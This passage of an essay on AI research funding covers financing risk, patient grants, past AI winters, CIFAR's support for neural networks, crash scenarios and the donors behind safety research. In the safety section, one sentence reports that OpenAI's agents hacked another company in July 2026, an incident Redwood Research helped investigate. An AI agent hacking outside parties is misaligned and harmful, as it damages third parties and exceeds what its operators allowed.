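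Carelessness alone wouldn't explain why the survivors of hot markets were better. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors backed riskier and more original companies. To check whether the money itself caused this, they looked at periods when buyout funds, which buy established companies, had recently raised a lot. Pension funds tend to put money into buyout and venture funds at the same time, so venture funds also had more to spend, for reasons unrelated to the quality of new ideas. The pattern still held. This is good evidence that booms fund more daring companies, but weaker evidence that investors will wait a long time for returns, because a daring company can also make money quickly.

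Their paper *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017) explains this by financing risk, the danger that a sound project will fail because later investors don't fund it. A simple example compares a risky start-up with a safer one. Each needs $10 million for a first test and, if the test works, another $50 million to finish.

| | Risky start-up | Safer start-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the test works | 20% | 90% |
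| Value if finished | $150 million | $75 million |
| Expected gain if later investors are certain to appear | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Expected gain if they appear only 40% of the time | −$2 million | −$1 million |
| Expected gain if investors provide all $60 million at the start | −$30 million | $7.5 million |

Both start-ups are good investments in a boom, when later funding is easy to find. If later funding becomes uncertain, both become bad investments, even though the research hasn't changed. The safer start-up can protect itself by raising all its money at the start, but the risky one can't. The last row assumes that a company with money in the bank will spend it even after a failed test, and the risky start-up fails its test four times out of five, while the safer one rarely does. Fear of a funding shortage therefore does the most damage to the most experimental projects.

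The fear that funding will dry up can also cause it to dry up. An investor who expects others to stay away next year won't pay for the first test this year, and if enough investors think this way, the money disappears. In a boom, investors expect one another to keep paying, which is enough to get some very unusual research started. That research could then lose its funding if investors' expectations change before it has results.

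SSI has raised much of the money it needs at the start. This gives it more protection than most start-ups have, but its investors have largely given up the chance to stop funding it after a failure while their losses are still small.

### Funding that tolerates failure

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Gustavo Manso worked out what kind of reward encourages people to try new methods. In his model, a researcher can use a known method or explore an untested one, and can return to the known method if the untested one fails.

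Suppose the known method succeeds in half of all years. The new one has a 20% chance of being a breakthrough that succeeds every year. Otherwise it fails in the first year, and the researcher uses the known method for the other four years.

| | Known method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success in year one | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of success in year five | 50% | 60% |
| Expected successes in five years | 2.5 | 2.6 |
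| Expected successes if funding stops after a failed first year | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Exploring is slightly better over five years, but a researcher who could lose the job after one bad year would be foolish to try it. Manso showed that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure and pays well for later success. It may even reward early failure, because early success suggests that the researcher played safe. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), by Florian Ederer and Manso, supports this with a laboratory experiment in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Participants whose pay depended only on profits in the second half of the experiment explored more and found better strategies than those paid for profits throughout.

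Medical research funding offers a real-world test. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, usually pays for a specified project for three to five years, and its reviewers like to see early results before they approve one. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, chose scientists instead of projects. It funded them for five years, let them change direction, and usually renewed their appointments at least once. If it didn't renew, it reduced the money gradually.

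In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso compared Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied mostly on NIH grants. The Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by about 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 96%. Hughes investigators also moved into new topics more often and published more papers that hardly anyone cited. We would expect more hits and more flops from scientists who were taking more risks.

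The two groups may have differed from the start, because the foundation picked its investigators for their promise and the researchers could match the groups only on observable traits, such as earlier publications. Hughes appointments also brought more money and prestige, so patience may explain only part of the difference. The comparison is still much closer to a fair test than anything available for AI labs.

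Investors in neolabs also choose people over projects, and founders who own shares gain most from late success. But the Hughes institute had scientists review the work after five years, and it didn't need to sell its stake to anyone. Britain's Sovereign AI fund, a government investor that has backed Ineffable, might also be able to wait, but most venture funds can't.

Patience also has a cost that can be easy to miss in Manso's result. In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who promise to tolerate failure will avoid the most radical projects, because those fail most often and the promise becomes too expensive. The risky start-up with a 20% chance, for example, is worth starting only if its investors will stop paying when the test fails. A foundation can accept that loss for the sake of the knowledge, but a venture fund has to earn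 the money back elsewhere. Venture capital therefore suits research that can fail quickly and cheaply. Research that takes many years to show whether it is working needs funding more like the Hughes money.

### Are the labs all chasing the same ideas?

Money in a boom may go to many copies of one fashionable idea, and world models are the obvious candidate. Besides AMI and World Labs, investors have backed Odyssey, which raised €267 million from a group including Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026). LeCun himself has said that "world model" is "quickly becoming a buzzword" (O'Brien, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026).

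Teams that copy an idea add less to the chance of success than they seem to. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being right, and a team working on a right idea succeeds half the time. One team then has a 5% chance of success. If five teams work separately on the same idea, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 9.7%, because they all fail if the idea is wrong. If they work on five unrelated ideas, the chance is 23%.

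Neolabs look more varied than this objection suggests. Radical describes six broad approaches, including models that keep learning after training, models that improve themselves, and systems that learn by trial and error in simulations. Several are based on the belief that today's language models will reach a limit, so their investors are paying for alternatives to what the biggest labs sell. The technical differences are real, although Radical profits from making the field look rich in ideas.

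The large companies may do more to narrow the field. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020) that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied than research at universities. Their data predate the neolabs, but if the same is true now, a start-up that hires a researcher from a large company may add variety, while one that hires from a university may reduce it.

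So far, neolabs seem to have taken more founders from companies than from universities. Radical counts more than 40 who came from Google DeepMind alone. But universities are losing people too. In November 2026, the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin launched Noeri, a lab working on self-improving AI, with $110 million (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Louis Castricato left Brown University to start a world-model company after eight years of studying language models. He told O'Brien that the field had "passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research".

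Companies were hiring away academics long before this boom. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The best evidence of harm comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), in which Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left American and Canadian universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities they left founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was clearest when the university lost tenured professors or specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's models. This suggests that students missed knowledge that was hard to get elsewhere.

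A professor who moves to a lab with thousands of chips may well do better research there. Likomanova's *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* compares neolabs to privately funded research institutions, but those institutions usually publish. If a lab releases as little as SSI has, other researchers can't build on its results and may spend years repeating experiments that have already failed there.

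## What happens to research when funding falls?

AI research has lost much of its funding twice, in the mid-1970s and again from 1987, in periods researchers call AI winters. In the 1970s, governments paid for nearly all AI research and made the cuts. The later winter began when companies stopped buying AI products.

### What survived two AI winters

In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, gave a few university laboratories millions of dollars a year and mostly let them choose their own projects.

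In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. He saw some value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but very little in general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs. These programs could solve small puzzles but failed on real problems, which had too many possibilities to search. A program that considers ten moves at each step has 1,000 sequences to check after three steps and ten billion after ten. After the council published the report in 1973, the British government stopped supporting AI research at most universities.

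American funders were losing patience too. In 1969, Congress had told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. DARPA had hoped Carnegie Mellon University would build a system that could take spoken commands from pilots, but the university's system understood words only in a restricted order. DARPA ended the contract, worth about $3 million a year, in the mid-1970s. Meanwhile, James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, had tried a statistical method called hidden Markov models, which later dominated commercial speech recognition for decades.

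Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to check customers' orders and saved tens of millions of dollars. Japan's government started a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Its goals included a self-driving military vehicle.

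Many companies ran their expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same programs. Lisp Machines Inc., one of the main manufacturers, went bankrupt the same year. Companies also found that expert systems cost a lot to maintain, since someone had to rewrite the rules whenever the business changed. DARPA's new managers cut AI funding sharply from 1987, and Japan's programme ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

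Some of the work still proved useful. The American military used a scheduling program from the Strategic Computing years in the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA officials later said that this program alone had repaid 30 years of AI funding. Other researchers carried on under names such as "machine learning", because the term "AI" had become a disadvantage in grant applications.

Funders were right in both AI winters that researchers had promised too much. But they were much worse at predicting which projects would matter later, and they cut some of the best ones too.

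### Neural networks and patient money

Neural networks are a famous example of research that needed long-term funding. These programs learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many connections. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks can't learn some elementary tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Most funders lost interest. Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972, the year Lighthill wrote his report, and later left for the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain.

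Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and Canada's science and engineering research council, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). In 2004, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led for ten years. Yann LeCun was among the early members. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 students.

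CIFAR spent very little on this research. The only available figure, about C$1 million a year, comes from *AI in Canada*, an unsigned website, so it is a rough guide at best. Over ten years that would be about C$10 million, less than Reflection AI now pays for two days of computing power. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists renewals in 2008 and 2014, so the researchers had four to six years between renewal decisions.

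In 2012, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The result convinced much of the industry that neural networks worked. Hinton had moved to Toronto 25 years earlier, in 1987, and a ten-year venture fund that backed him then would have closed long before the contest.

Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) quotes Hinton as saying "I would never have moved here" without CIFAR, though in an interview that CIFAR published, he said the fellowship was "partly" the reason. But the 2012 system also needed things CIFAR didn't pay for. Hinton's team trained it on graphics chips developed for video games, using more than a million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group had assembled in the United States. The best-known early result from CIFAR's circle, a 2006 method for training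 networks one layer at a time, wasn't part of the winning system. Other groups had also kept working on neural networks, including Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Munich.

Deep learning would therefore probably have arrived without CIFAR, perhaps some years later. CIFAR kept a few scattered believers in touch with one another and helped them train students, which was worth far more than it cost. It is also an unusually lucky example, because people rarely write about funders who patiently support ideas that fail.

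CIFAR itself lost funding despite its success. Ontario agreed in 2018 to give it C$4 million a year for five years, but a new provincial government stopped after the first payment. The news came about two months after Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

### Research after the dot-com crash

The crash of 2000 hit young companies' research hardest. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied American high-technology firms and found that young firms spent more on research when they had more cash coming in or had sold more shares, while mature firms did not. The effect on young firms was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s research boom.

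The supply of finance is a convincing explanation for these changes in research, though not the only possible one. Investors may have given money to firms that already had better research to do. But mature firms in the same industries could use the same new technologies, and their research didn't rise and fall with funding in this way.

Much of this damage doesn't show up in national totals. Company research in the United States fell by only about 4% in 2002, because large firms did most of it and many of them continued. But a small firm that couldn't sell shares might have had to stop its research entirely.

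Research at a large company can collapse too, as it did at Bell Labs. Scientists there invented the transistor and the Unix operating system, and LeCun developed a type of neural network that banks used to read cheques. By the time of the crash, most of Bell Labs belonged to Lucent, the equipment maker that had lent heavily to its customers. Lucent's annual sales fell from more than $30 billion in 1999 to about $8.5 billion in 2003, partly because it had spun off some businesses. A long-term research budget set at 1% of those sales would have fallen from $300 million to $85 million.

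But Bell Labs began losing its protection from competition long before the crash. Until 1984 its owner, AT&T, had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, so callers paid for the research through their bills and no competitor could undercut AT&T. AT&T lost its local telephone companies that year, and in 1996 it split again and created Lucent. Lucent's successor gave up most basic physics research at Bell Labs in 2008. The crash probably sped up a decline that competition had already started.

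After LeCun left AT&T in 2002, the research survived because he could continue it at New York University, where he became a professor the following year.

### A mild case: hyperscalers stop increasing their spending

AI investment could slow without a crash. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) cites projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. In a mild slowdown, they might keep investing $800 billion a year. Ma quotes the market strategist Ed Yardeni, who thinks limits on spending would make the boom last longer by reducing the risk of overbuilding.

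The market already shows signs of loosening. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose over 2026 as a whole while the price of using AI models plunged. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. Then, in late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. SpaceX cut the rent for one recent Nvidia chip by almost 30%, from $15.50 to about $11, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This evidence covers only a few weeks, and some of it comes from a newsletter, so the change may be temporary.

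In the mild case, computing would get cheaper, because $800 billion a year still buys an enormous number of new chips. That would help exploratory research. When customers are waiting for capacity, a lab loses a sale for every chip it gives its researchers, but it can let them use idle chips at almost no cost.

The effect on the hyperscalers' own researchers would depend largely on whether investors watched cash or profit. If Amazon's cash from operations rose by another 29% while spending stayed level, its free cash flow would improve from minus $42.4 billion to about $6 billion. But another year of buying at the 2026 rate would still hold down reported profits, because it would add about $92 billion a year to the four largest hyperscalers' depreciation if servers last six years. Managers who wanted to protect profits could stop hiring or close a few research groups with no foreseeable product,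 but they would not need to make deep cuts.

Universities might benefit overall. They could rent chips more cheaply and would lose fewer professors to companies, and most of their research grants don't depend on AI share prices.

Borrowers with weak finances would lose out. Ma reports that small cloud companies' borrowing costs have already soared. Some start-ups would also fail to raise their next round, including a few with good ideas.

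### A severe case: the labs can't raise money

Generative AI companies raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly double the total for all of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). In a severe downturn, most of this funding would stop. Croucher warns that a long crash could deprive promising start-ups of funding along with speculative ones.

OpenAI's reported results show how deep the cuts might go. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in about $10 billion and spent about $21 billion. If $5 billion of that spending went on answering users' requests, which it has to keep doing to earn the revenue, it had $5 billion left to cover $16 billion of other costs. Once its reserves ran out, OpenAI would have to cut those costs by more than two thirds. If they included more than $5 billion in rent it couldn't cancel, it would still lose money even after dismissing every researcher. It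 would then need better terms from its suppliers, or a buyer. Anthropic is safer because it comes close to covering its costs and has just raised more than $100 billion.

Cancelling experiments wouldn't save much if a lab had to pay for the chips anyway. The lab could sublet them, as some start-ups are already quietly trying to do, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, but in a glut it would get very little for them. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour, so an owner with no better offer would gain by renting it out for 50 cents. With $1 million, a university could run 49 of these chips for a year at the March 2026 price of about $2.35 an hour, or 228 at 50 cents. Those 228 chips would be far too few to train a leading model but enough to test many new ideas.

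A commenter on the essay *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* expects research budgets to shrink quickly and computing to become cheap, since companies can cut research at short notice but have already paid for the data centres. The essayist replies that the remaining researchers would no longer be under pressure to release products and might use the cheap chips to invent better designs. This is speculation, and it requires someone to pay the researchers' salaries, but the history of neural networks makes it plausible.

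Well-known researchers would find work at Google or at a start-up that had raised enough money before the crash. Younger ones would have fewer places to go, and some would leave the field. A crash could also discourage students from entering it. After the dot-com crash, the share of new American undergraduates planning to study computer science fell by about 70% between 2000 and 2005, according to surveys by the University of California, Los Angeles.

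If private investment fell, governments couldn't easily replace it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year. Private investment was $285.9 billion in 2025, so a 10% fall would remove almost 17 times what the government spent in an average year. But much of that private money went on chips and sales staff, so governments wouldn't need to replace all of it to keep research going.

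A severe AI winter might also slow progress less than earlier ones did. When DARPA stopped paying for AI research in the 1970s, the researchers it had funded stopped working on it. Today AI models do part of the work of building their successors, as *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) notes about Anthropic. A lab with half its staff and plenty of idle chips might therefore progress at much more than half its previous pace.

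### Who pays for safety research?

AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has unusual funders. Some of it happens inside the labs, and wealthy donors pay for most of the rest. The table uses estimates of the six largest donors' 2026 giving from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Where the money comes from | Link to AI shares |
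| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | Indirect, through any Meta shares they still own |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI | Very strong |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises | Depends on the donor |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Its own funds | Some, since it also invests for profit in its fields |
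| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors, none employed by major AI companies | Weaker |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz | Some, since Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic |

These add up to about $1.7 billion, though some money may be counted twice. About 15% comes from the OpenAI Foundation and depends directly on the value of an AI lab. About 60% comes from Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the total depends more on one couple's fortune than on any lab's share price.

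The labs don't publish their safety budgets. If the three largest employed 500 safety researchers between them, at $2 million each including computing power, they would spend $1 billion a year. Labs and the OpenAI Foundation would then provide almost half of all safety research funding. With half as many researchers, their share would be about a third.

This dependence could soon grow. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, and its employees have pledged shares that the company will match. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) values these three pools at about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95 and $144 billion when they closed at $87.64. Every $1 change in the share price moves their value by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as the six funders expect to give in 2026. Most of the money may go to other causes, such as global health. The co-founders have separately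 promised 80% of their own shares, but they can withdraw that pledge. It was worth nearly $80 billion in October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the offer price in November.

Little of this money has arrived. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A crash before then would mostly destroy money that safety groups haven't yet received.

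### Would a crash starve safety research or give it time?

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI systems just as the case for checking them grew stronger. Its examples include Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that such groups "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

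Existing grants would lessen the effect of a fall in funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment. The field is also short of grantmakers as well as money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient, says that most of the available capital is held up by a shortage of people who can find and check good projects. A moderate fall in donors' wealth might therefore do the field very little harm, and layoffs at the labs would make it easier to hire.

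The groups most at risk are those that expand now because they expect Anthropic money later. Safety groups faced a similar problem in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and nonprofits suddenly lost the grants they had relied on from its foundation. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that FTX's bankruptcy also led to demands that nonprofits return money they had already received, whereas a fall in Anthropic's share price would give nobody a reason to ask for donations back.

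The case for welcoming a crash is that it would give safety researchers more time before AI became dangerously capable. But if their funding fell by half, they would need twice as long to do the same amount of work, and if it fell by 30%, they would need about 43% longer. A crash could easily cut safety funding by more than it slowed AI, especially if cheap chips and AI researchers kept progress going.

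In remarks that Huamani quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes slowing down by choice. He compares the company to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but chooses 90, and says it puts the rest of its effort into building models "in the right way". A company can do this only while it has resources to spare. A lab that slows down because it has run out of money has none left for safety, and may feel pressure to release a model early to bring in revenue.

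*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that labs weakened by a crash would find it harder to fight off restrictions. But its author also expects public scepticism about AI to peak after a crash, so people would laugh at warnings about powerful systems and lawmakers might see no need for new rules.

For safety research, the mild case looks better than the present boom or a crash, because donors would stay rich while the labs moved a little more slowly. In the severe case, research that needs the newest models would probably suffer first, since outside testers depend on access and help from labs that would be cutting staff. Mathematical work on alignment needs less from the labs, and a team doing that work could gain from a crash if it had already received a grant covering several years.
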